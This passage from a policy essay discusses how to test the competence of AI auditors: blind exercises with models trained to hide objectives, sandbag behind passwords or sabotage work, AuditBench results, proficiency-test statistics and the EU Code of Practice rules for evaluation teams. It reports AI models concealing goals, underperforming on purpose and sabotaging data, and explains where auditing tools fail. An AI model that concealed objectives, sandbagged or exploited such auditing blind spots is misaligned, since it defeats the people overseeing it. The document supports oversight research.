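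Similarly, an auditor with a checklist could have ticked off OpenAI's alert of 27 June, the tracing and the decision, even though that decision allowed a dangerous test to continue. To find the fault, the auditor would have had to understand what the agents were doing and ask why the staff thought it was safe. Another difficulty, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, is that AI evaluators often can't see how a model arrives at its answers, whereas traditional software auditors can inspect the code.

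Brundage and colleagues accept that audits could become box-ticking. To avoid this, they argue that standards should set general goals while auditors adapt their methods, follow unexpected leads and actively try to break safeguards. Gomez and colleagues add that governance audits need support from technical ones. A combined audit might well have caught the failures at Equifax, because testers could have looked for the unrepaired weaknesses directly. But giving auditors more freedom makes the result depend more on their judgment, so a company could shop around for a lenient auditor. Readers therefore need more evidence of the auditor's competence when an audit relies less on a checklist.

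Even a highly skilled auditor may have incentives not to look closely, and better training would not change them. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl compares proposals for licensed AI verifiers with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to another agency if one hesitated to give the top rating. He also notes that the accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000.

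Brundage and colleagues would address Scholl's main concern with standard contracts, an oversight body that can withdraw credentials and, eventually, payment that doesn't come directly from the company under audit. The payment arrangement is still undecided, and they only call for urgent research into the alternatives. Scholl points out that assigning auditors at random would stop companies from choosing lenient ones, but would also weaken the competition that is supposed to improve auditors' methods. That trade-off seems worthwhile for safety audits, because a developer that chooses its own auditor may reward speed and leniency more than better methods.

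Repeating an audit with a second team would help expose both leniency and careless work. If the two teams disagreed, the oversight body would know that at least one of them had probably made a mistake. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because auditors with the same training could overlook the same danger.

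## Testing audit teams on models with known faults

Auditors' mistakes are easier to spot when someone already knows what is wrong with the model. In a blind auditing exercise, researchers train a model to have a fault, give it to auditors without telling them what the fault is, and compare the auditors' findings with the actual fault. Anthropic and AISI have run several of these exercises since March 2025, mainly to learn whether auditing methods work, but the exercises could also measure the auditors' competence.

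### Anthropic's model with a hidden objective

Later exercises build on one that Anthropic published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in training, even when this went against what users wanted. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they gave it information on 52 invented biases that such graders might have, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate where it doesn't belong. Then they trained it to conceal the objective when asked. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, said the project took several months.

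Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, and samples of its training data, so they could study its internal workings. All three found the objective. The fourth team had only API access, so it could only send the model prompts and read the replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

Researchers could expose the objective by making the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The concealment training had covered only what the model wrote as an assistant, and Samuel Marks, a lead author, told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". Researchers also looked for internal features that became active when the model pursued its objective, even in reply to harmless questions.

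### How much of the result was access

Three successes and one failure are weak evidence that access matters. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the API-only team would still have been the one to fail a quarter of the time. But two papers also point to access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes the successes largely to access to the training data. Anthropic later gave AI agents the same challenge, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that tools for searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were key to winning. An auditor who can search the data for odd claims about reward models probably needs less insight than one who has to guess from conversations.

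The exercise is therefore weak evidence about whether any of the four teams was more skilled than the others. To separate the effect of skill from that of access, Anthropic would have needed several teams at each level of access, or a second model on which the teams swapped access levels.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied access without human auditors. They trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied how much of the target model each network could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. For each combination they kept the best-scoring design, which largely removes the effect of an auditor's skill. The value of access depended on the task:

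- To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than access did.
- To detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, seeing one internal layer was crucial, while more data and computing power helped modestly.

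An organiser who wants to measure skill should therefore give every team the same access, number of queries and computing budget. Otherwise a good team might fail because it ran out of queries. The exact trade-offs may not carry over to human teams, since the first two tasks used small classifiers and Goyal and colleagues say other audit methods could do better with the same resources.

### Skilled auditors with good access can still fail

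AISI and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI ran a harder exercise, which dealt with sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one group of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were sound. The group could also give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

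A second group of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They could study the models' internals as well as their answers, but they classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right. Flagging every model without testing would also have got two right, and flagging none would have got three.

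The auditors' main mistake was to rely too heavily on reading transcripts, where the planted habits made sound models look suspicious. One of their tools correctly flagged a sandbagging model on many tests, but it also reacted to the planted habits, and the auditors couldn't tell how much to trust it. In an easier practice round, with 40 person-hours and less effort made to deceive the auditors, the same basic methods had mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagging model. An examiner who had seen only the practice round might have passed this team.

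To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any sound model was. A referee also had to rate the clarity of their evidence at four or more out of seven for each model they flagged. An exam for auditors could usefully use these rules, because they penalise false alarms and lucky guesses.

Anthropic had a much better result a month later, but on easier models. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two sound versions. An AI agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. One person, Sam Bowman, then had two hours to study the results, and he classified all five models correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each model would do this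 about 3% of the time.

Bowman has a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, so the exercise tested someone who does the job. But the researchers had not trained the saboteur models to hide their behaviour, and some produced text that stated their intentions outright. The two exercises had the same number of models, but one took two hours, while a team with 240 hours failed the other. A score means little unless the reader also knows how hard the models were to audit. An organiser could establish this by trying the models on several teams of known experience.

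### AI agents as auditors, and how a team should judge its tools

Human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, and experts are too scarce to run it with dozens of fresh teams. Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents audit Anthropic's hidden-objective model, since agents can repeat the exercise any number of times with no memory of earlier attempts. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. A second kind of agent, built to search broadly for problems, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many worrying transcripts it produced.

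Part of an auditor's competence is knowing when to go back to the raw records, because someone who relies on an agent's summary could miss a fault that the agent recorded. In the sabotage exercise, the agent's overall report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence got lost when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

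In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much different tools help with auditing. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | How often it identified the behaviour |
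|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a technique meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The last technique made results worse because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. The agent also sometimes failed to benefit from useful tools. When researchers gave it a tool for having the target continue a text, but without the second model's help, the agent never used the tool in two-thirds of runs. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for a tendency to agree with users. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference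 between what a tool can show and what an agent does with it.

A stronger agent might do better, and the researchers expect that the gap may narrow. Agents are also imperfect stand-ins for people. Bricken and colleagues note that theirs sometimes lost track during long investigations in ways a human wouldn't. The results show that a team can't assume a tool helps just because it produces relevant evidence, but they don't establish which tools would help a human team.

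Before relying on a tool, a team should test it on both sound models and models with known faults. Suppose a tool flags 90% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones, and one model in ten is faulty. Among 100 models, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 18, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A team that had tested the tool only on faulty models would not know how often it flags sound ones. *AuditBench* has a similar weakness as an exam, because every model has a planted fault and the agent may submit ten guesses and can pass on any one of them.

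Teams that audit with AI agents should use those agents in the exam. A pass would then be evidence that those people are competent when using that agent, and the organiser would have to decide how large a change in the agent requires a new exam.

### How laboratories use proficiency testing

In a typical proficiency testing scheme, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, which analyse it by their usual methods and report what they find. For a measurement, the organiser commonly calculates a score:

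z = (reported value − reference value) ÷ accepted standard deviation

A score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory, and a score below −3 or above 3 calls for an investigation. If a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the accepted standard deviation is 1, a laboratory that reports 13.5 has a score of 3.5 and needs to find its mistake. Forensic laboratories also test judgments that aren't measured on a numerical scale, such as whether two fingerprints came from the same person. Finding a model's hidden objective is more like comparing fingerprints than measuring lead.

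The international standard ISO/IEC 17043:2023 sets requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of organisations that run these schemes. Kalkar and colleagues want organisers of tests for AI evaluators to follow it, and see the tests as a step towards professional certificates. Following the standard would make the organiser more trustworthy, but someone would still have to decide which faults an AI auditor should be able to find.

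An organiser of AI tests would first have to prove that the answer key is right, which is harder than preparing a water sample with a known amount of lead. In AISI's exercise, a sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when it received the password, and a sound model could score no more than five points below the original model it was made from. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of their models through 50 scenarios designed to bring out the planted behaviour, and checked that it appeared more often than in the original model.

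Impartiality may be a bigger problem. Anthropic built or helped to build the models in most of these exercises. If it also ran the official exam, a developer would be helping to decide who is qualified to audit developers. A government institute or a university would be a better organiser, if it could recruit people who can plant convincing faults.

Kalkar and colleagues want blind cases hidden in evaluators' routine work, but these would be difficult and slow to run if each one were a whole model. The developer would have to present the model as a real release candidate, and someone would have to reveal that it was a test before the auditor's warning reached the public. An auditor with 20 assignments a year, one in ten of them a blind case, would need five years to complete ten blind cases.

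Smaller blind cases would be quicker. An organiser could insert a few altered transcripts among the thousands a team reads, or make a benchmark task impossible, and see whether anyone notices. Such cases would test the team's routine care, but not its ability to find a well-hidden objective.

### How many faults a test needs

A team with a real detection rate of 90% can have a bad day, and a much weaker team can be lucky. If a test has n planted faults and a pass mark of m, and a team detects each fault independently with probability p, its chance of passing is:

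P(pass) = the sum, for k from m to n, of [n! ÷ (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

| Planted faults | Pass mark | A team that detects 90% passes | A team that detects 60% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 66% | 13% |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 48% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 17% |
| 30 | 24 | 97% | 2% |

Anthropic's 2025 exercise used a model with one known fault, so most weak teams would have passed it as an exam. Requiring teams to find all of four faults would fail nearly all the weak teams, but also a third of the good ones. Lowering the pass mark to three would let almost half the weak teams through. Ten faults with a pass mark of eight is a reasonable compromise, as long as the organiser limits resits, because a weak team with three attempts on fresh models would have a 42% chance of passing at least once.

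The test also needs sound models, since a team that calls every model faulty would find all ten faults. Suppose the organiser adds ten sound models and allows two false alarms. A team that detects 90% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound models would pass both parts about 86% of the time, while a team that flags everything would always fail. But AISI's auditors spent 48 person-hours per model, and at that rate a team of four would need six weeks to audit all 20 models.

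The formula also assumes that finding one fault doesn't make it easier to find the next. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training in concealment. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. If an organiser plants ten faults in the same way, a team with the right tool may find nearly all of them and a team without it almost none. Those ten faults would provide far less evidence than ten independent ones, so an organiser should vary both the faults and how it plants them.

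### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments already compare evaluators' work to some extent. Before publishing *Best Practice* in 2026, the network of national institutes ran three joint testing exercises as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the first, a pilot, members tested models, debugged the code together and compared results. They found that small differences in method could greatly change the results.

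Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second joint testing exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025. It examined whether results changed with the language of the test and how well AI graders performed compared with human graders. The third exercise dealt with AI agents, and the network published the results in July 2025. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the third exercise's cyber security tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

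In the third exercise, AISI reports that one model safely passed at most about 57% of tests in any language, and the other at most about 35%. Overall, the pass rate was slightly higher in English, at around 40%, than in other languages, but in some cases it was lower. In an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation, the highest rates were about 99%. AISI suggests that agents may be harder to make safe, but warns that the two exercises used different models, amounts of data and topics.

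These comparisons provide only limited evidence of the institutes' own competence. If each institute tests in its own language, a gap between two scores could come from the model's command of the language, the translation, the grader or the staff. The exercises also had no planted faults, so even perfect agreement would not prove that the institutes were right. The results could still help an organiser set the accepted standard deviation in a future proficiency test, because they show how much competent teams differ when they try to do the same thing.

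The network could run a proper proficiency test with fairly small changes. One institute could prepare models with known faults and give them to the others with the same tasks, access and budget. The members could take turns as organiser, so that each would be tested by its peers and none would have to build all the models. The institutes could then exchange transcripts and regrade each other's to learn why their results differed. If two institutes' results matched once both used the same grader, the difference would have come from the grading.

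### Artificial faults, leaked models and coaching

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into a model deliberately and narrowly, which may leave clearer traces inside it than a fault that emerges gradually in ordinary training. But planted faults could also be harder to find. The sandbagging models in AISI's exercise had no need to reason about their deception, whereas a model that really schemed might reveal its deception in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues accept that such a model could be either easier or harder to catch.

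The difference between planted and natural hidden goals matters when someone uses a team's exam score to interpret a clean report. Marks told VentureBeat that Anthropic would like to give a model to the best people at finding hidden goals and take some assurance if they found none. Suppose one model in ten has a natural hidden goal, and a team finds 90% of planted goals but wrongly flags 10% of sound models. If the team finds natural goals just as often, the chance that a model with a clean report has one falls from 10% to about 1%. If it finds only 40% of natural goals, the chance falls to about 7%.

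The incidents of 2026 could provide more natural test material. Developers hold logs of real misbehaviour, and investigators have worked out much of what happened. An organiser could give auditors the records from the days before a little-known incident and ask whether the tests should continue. However, there are few such cases, and auditors who had read about one could not be tested on it.

Leaks are a problem for planted faults as well. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) released a copy of Anthropic's hidden-objective model. The models from *AuditBench* and AISI's exercise are public too. Researchers need such releases to improve their tools, but anyone can now practise on these models, so they are no longer suitable for an exam. An AI agent's training data might even include descriptions of the faults. Organisers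 would have to build new models for each round and keep them secret until it ended. Building them is probably getting easier, since *AuditBench* used largely automated methods to produce dozens of models, whereas Anthropic's first took months.

Teams could still train for the kind of fault they expect. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they used the hidden-objective model both to develop their agent and to measure it, so the agent may succeed less often on other models. Preparation is harmless if it makes auditors better at the real work, but harmful if it teaches them the examiner's habits, such as always putting the fault in the political answers. In the lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues, deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the auditing networks' training. An organiser can check for the same weakness in people by including at least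 one kind of fault that no earlier round has used and reporting the score on it separately.

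## The EU Code of Practice: written qualifications for evaluation teams

The European Union's Code of Practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models lists the kinds of education and experience an evaluation team should have. Independent experts wrote the Code, which came out in July 2025. The EU does not require evaluators to look for planted faults or take any other exam.

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply. Following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does not conclusively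 prove that a company has met its legal duties.

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, get access to models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has said that, for signatories, it will focus on whether they keep to the Code, and its AI Office checks this.

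The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which pose what the AI Act calls "systemic risk". Developers must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Appendix 3 contains the rules on evaluation teams and covers the full risk assessment a company carries out before it puts a model on the market. The lighter checks during development do not have to follow this appendix, so the Code sets no qualifications for people who run automated tests on a partly trained model, even though the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before any release.

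### Appendix 3.4: the qualifications

Under Appendix 3.4, developers must ensure that their evaluation teams "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge" of the risk. This duty applies to the team as a whole, so a virologist on the team does not need to know how to program. But a team of engineers with no biologist would not be enough for a biological risk.

The appendix then gives three "indicative" qualifications:

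- a PhD relevant to the risk, recognised and peer-reviewed publications about it, or a similar level of experience in research or engineering
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is also peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is very new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge

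"Indicative" suggests that other evidence could be enough. The three are alternatives, so nobody needs more than one. Each can count as evidence of technical expertise, domain knowledge or both. A developer could therefore present a doctorate in network security as technical expertise, although it doesn't show whether its holder can bring out a language model's abilities.

All three qualifications must be relevant to the risk. This makes sense for domain knowledge but is awkward for skills that every evaluation needs. A statistician with ten years of experience in clinical trials has no obvious qualification relevant to cyberattacks, but may be the only person who notices that a test is too small.

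### What developers owe the team

Even qualified evaluators need access, information, time, computing power and colleagues, and Appendix 3.4 obliges developers to provide enough of each. Where appropriate, access includes the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can also include data from inside the model, such as activations (the signals it produces as it processes text), gradients (which show how small internal changes would alter its output) and logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next word). Developers have to take security into account when they grant access this deep. The information they must give the team includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it) and relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.

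The team should also have time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" its tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is consistent with AISI's 2024 estimate of several weeks for its most thorough testing. But because the figure is an example, a developer could argue that a simple test needs less time.

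The computing budget must allow for long runs and repeats. Developers must also pay for engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, like those that lowered the score from 50% to 38% in the invented benchmark.

The Code requires "adequate" staffing but doesn't suggest a number of people. One evaluator working for 20 days would fit the example, and so would five, who would have 100 working days between them. A developer that uses outside evaluators may accept their assurance that they have enough staff.

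### Three levels of access

The Code also leaves developers to work out how much access is adequate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three Access Levels to make this more concrete. These levels are separate from Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels for audits.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | When it might be suitable |
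|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning; switch safety filters off; test versions without safety training | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, brief statements about internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low risk |
| AL2 | Also train the model further on their own data, change how it chooses words and see how probable each word was | Also how the company ran its own tests and set up the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater abilities than earlier ones |
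| AL3 | Also inspect and change internal signals, and set their own objective for further training | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the Code's definition of "appropriate", which covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They treat AL1 as current best practice and the minimum for frontier models, and think developers could already provide AL2. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried AL3 on a closed model. Some of the embedded evaluators who started work that autumn may get closer to it.

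Charnock and colleagues' minimum may be too low. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the Code's interpretation, states that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Few people would claim that a week or a month of prompting could do that for a leading new model. On that reading, AL2 would be the normal standard and AL1 the exception. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code is open to interpretation and that best practice may not always be enough to comply.

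Deeper access also requires different skills. Someone who knows the subject can learn a lot by reading a model's answers, but activations are useful only to people who have studied how models work internally. The Code lists the same qualifications whatever access the team receives, so a developer could give a fully qualified team activations that none of its members know how to use.

### Appendix 3.5: outside evaluators

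Besides their own tests, developers must have independent outsiders evaluate the model. An outside evaluator, whether a person or an organisation, must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The Code does not specify how much income from one developer would make an evaluator financially dependent.

Appendix 3.5 requires these evaluators to have significant domain expertise as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have appropriate information security and agree to protect commercially confidential information if they need to see it.

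Outsiders have to meet all three criteria, so their test is stricter than Appendix 3.4, which lists alternatives. A new firm of excellent hackers who had never evaluated a model would not qualify, but a developer could hire the same people for its own team straight away. The stricter test protects developers and the public from beginners, but it also makes it hard for new firms to get the work that would give them experience. They could perhaps start as subcontractors to an established evaluator.

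A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it fails to appoint anyone adequately qualified. To use the second exemption, it must first search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to delay the release.

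A developer may fail to appoint an outside evaluator even though qualified ones exist, because they are busy or refuse its terms. The developer also judges who is adequately qualified, at least at first, so a high standard could reduce outside testing. A company that required ten years' experience of testing AI agents would find nobody and could then release the model without an outside evaluation. The AI Office could object to such an obvious trick, but it would have more trouble objecting to a standard that was only slightly too high.

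After release, developers must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one, and publish suitable criteria for choosing among applicants. Outsiders could compare these criteria to see how each company interprets competence.

### An invented cyber team

Suppose a developer forms a team of five to find out whether its new model could help criminals attack a power grid.

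| Member | Background | Qualified under Appendix 3.4? |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | PhD in network security from 2012; has never tested a language model | Yes, through her PhD |
| Ben | Six years as a penetration tester; no degree; has never tested a language model | Yes, through his work |
| Chloe | Left university last year; designed a published hacking benchmark that many laboratories use | Yes, through her benchmark |
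| David | Two years of elicitation work at the developer; no publications | Unclear; his work might count as equivalent engineering experience |
| Elena | PhD in statistics; ten years of clinical trials | Probably not, unless the field counts as very new and her knowledge as directly transferable |

The Code does not specify how many members need a qualification. If every member needs one, the invented team probably fails because of Elena. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has a looser version in which each team will "include members with at least one" of the qualifications, which the invented team easily meets. On a third reading, someone on the team must provide the technical expertise and someone must provide the domain knowledge. This reading best fits the duty at the start of the appendix, and the team passes on it too, because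 Chloe knows how to test models and Ben knows how attackers work.

If David and Elena left, the team would look more qualified on paper, since all three remaining members clearly qualify. But it would lose its specialist in bringing out the model's abilities and the person best able to tell a real difference from chance.

If Chloe left as well, only Amira and Ben would remain, and neither has tested a language model. The developer might still argue that the team complies, because network security is both a technical skill and the field in which the harm would occur. The Code does not define technical expertise clearly enough to settle the matter. The argument would be much weaker for a team of two virologists.

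The full team would probably have enough expertise to qualify as outside evaluators, because Chloe and David have experience with models. Amira and Ben on their own would not qualify.

The Code does not specify whether a qualification can go out of date. Amira, for example, finished her doctorate before today's language models existed. It is also unclear whether a specialist who advises for one afternoon counts as part of the team. If so, the developer could call almost any group qualified by briefly adding a well-known professor.

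### Qualifications without a test of performance

None of the three qualifications measures how well a person evaluates models. Designing a recognised evaluation method comes closest, because other researchers have at least reviewed the work or chosen to use it. But popular methods can contain serious mistakes, such as the wrong answers in τ-bench, and someone who designed a hacking benchmark with similar errors would still qualify.

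The biology trial run by Active Site shows that well-qualified teams can also make mistakes. Its virology advisers, trial designers and statistical analysts would very probably have satisfied Appendix 3.4, but the trial had only about a quarter of the participants it needed. A regulator might have spotted this problem by checking the sample-size calculation and the assumptions behind it, but not by checking the team's qualifications.

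Other parts of Appendix 3 help because they set standards for the evaluation itself. Results should be as accurate as is scientifically possible in the test setting, indicate reasonably well how the model behaves elsewhere, and be reproducible. The European Commission's list of ways to demonstrate accuracy includes large enough samples, measures of statistical power and detailed inspection of transcripts. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage. A developer could therefore have a qualified team without a statistician and still break the Code by running a test that was far too small.

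The AI Office can check some of this through the Model Report, which each developer must send before putting a model on the market. The developer must explain in it how the team ran and scored its evaluations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the invented benchmark, where 30 of 200 tasks were broken, five random samples would have only about a 56% chance of including a broken task, and someone at the AI Office would then have to recognise the fault. The office can ask for more samples, and probably should whenever a result is important.

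Developers must also describe in the report their internal teams' access and resources, but this requirement does not cover the members' qualifications. To find out that a team consisted of Amira and Ben, the AI Office would probably have to ask.

### Reasons to keep the wording loose

Stricter requirements would have been difficult to write in 2025. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect that August, so if the Code had required three years' experience of testing AI chatbots, candidates would have needed to start before ChatGPT came out. A compulsory doctorate would have excluded Ben, who may understand real attacks better than anyone else on the team. Stricter rules would also have shrunk an already small pool of qualified people.

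Methods also change quickly. The Code's drafters acknowledged that finding the most effective ways to make models safe "remains an evolving challenge". A detailed list of required skills might, for example, have left out the study of groups of agents, which OpenAI's incident responders needed a year later. Companies might also have hired people who fit the list rather than people suited to the problem.

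The qualifications are only indicative, so a developer could also present better evidence of its team's competence under the existing wording. For example, if someone organised a good proficiency test next year, the developer could submit its team's score to the AI Office.

These are good reasons for a broad and flexible list, but much weaker ones for the rule on staffing. An evaluator that wants a contract has an incentive to claim that it has enough people, and a developer in a hurry has little reason to doubt it. Developers could easily ask how many people will work on the evaluation and for how many hours each, and pass the answer on to the AI Office, without excluding anyone from a young field.

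### What developers make public

The public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove sensitive commercial information.

The passage on evaluation teams in METR's template repeats the Code's qualifications in slightly different words. The template has blanks for a company's own risk levels and security measures, but none for who its evaluators are or what they can do. A company could copy the passage into its framework without telling readers anything about its staff.

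The template is more demanding about what developers should tell evaluators. Developers would say whether they had spent at least one person-week on bringing out the model's abilities in complex agent tasks. They would also say whether someone with general experience of language models, simple existing tools and the same access as the evaluators could be expected to match the developer's own best results. If the answer to this second question is no, the evaluators know that a low score may reflect their lack of tools or inside knowledge.

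Summaries of the rules can omit important details. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. It summarizes them as requiring outside evaluators to have "relevant technical expertise (academic or professional)", and omits domain expertise and experience in evaluating models. An engineer who knew nothing about biology could meet that description but be unfit to judge a biological risk.

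Access and time are easier to compare with the Code because some companies and evaluators disclose them. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues, who count such access as state of the art. But outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the Code, had only about a week. Charnock and colleagues also found no sign that any company had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

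SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra in 2026, a fifth of the 20 days the Code gives as an example. This does not prove that OpenAI broke the Code, since the figure is not binding and other evaluators may have had longer. But even a well-qualified team would find it hard to design, debug, run and analyse a new biology test in four days.

### The AI Office's own evaluators

The first draft of the Code would have given the AI Office a larger role in testing. The Decoder reported that the draft listed the office and third parties as possible sources of independent expert testing before release. In the final version, developers find their own outside evaluators, and the AI Office's only role in Appendix 3.5 is to help smaller companies that ask for support.

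Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can still appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific panel, to evaluate models. Under Article 68, the experts must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

These criteria are as open-ended as the Code's, and weaker in one respect, because they do not require knowledge of biology, cyber security or another field where harm might occur. The Commission would have to add that requirement itself when it put a team together. The accuracy criterion does at least concern performance, but Article 68 does not explain how to measure accuracy.

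The AI Office could also clarify the Code's wording without amending it. It chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could agree on how many members of a team need a qualification, or what makes an outside evaluator adequately qualified. But its members are the companies that have to follow the rules, so the AI Office would need to make sure they did not choose the interpretation that is easiest to meet.

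### A proposal for EU accreditation

While the Code was still in draft, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) proposed that the AI Office supervise outside evaluators through an accreditation scheme with high standards of competence, independence and organisational integrity. It also recommended that governments fund new evaluators through grants and competitions and expand their own testing capacity.

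One argument for outside evaluation is that a developer that relies only on internal tests both sets the tests and judges the results. EU law already requires outside checks on risky products such as medical devices and machinery, and yearly independent audits of very large online platforms. Small AI companies would also benefit from outside evaluators, because they can't afford to employ every kind of specialist.

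Soder and Oueslati cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about relying on internal checks, but both companies had outside auditors who failed to stop the fraud. These cases suggest that outside evaluators need supervision, so they support accreditation better than they support outside testing itself.

Soder and Oueslati also wanted outside assessments to be compulsory unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code has a similar exemption, with 20 business days as an example search period, but no accreditation scheme. The exemption would have worked better with one. If the AI Office kept a public list of accredited evaluators, a developer would find it much harder to claim that nobody was qualified. The office could also ask listed evaluators whether the developer had contacted them and what terms it had offered.

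However, a list could favour established evaluators and keep out newcomers, especially if the AI Office were slow to process applications. Developers might also stop checking whether an accredited evaluator had the right skills for a particular risk. The office could reduce this problem by accrediting evaluators separately for biology, cyber security and other fields.

The proposal does not explain how the AI Office would test competence. If the office accepted degrees, publications and years of work, accreditation would add official approval to evidence that developers can already collect themselves. Amira and Ben might well be accredited, while David, the team's elicitation specialist, might not.

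## California, Illinois and other US laws on who may audit AI

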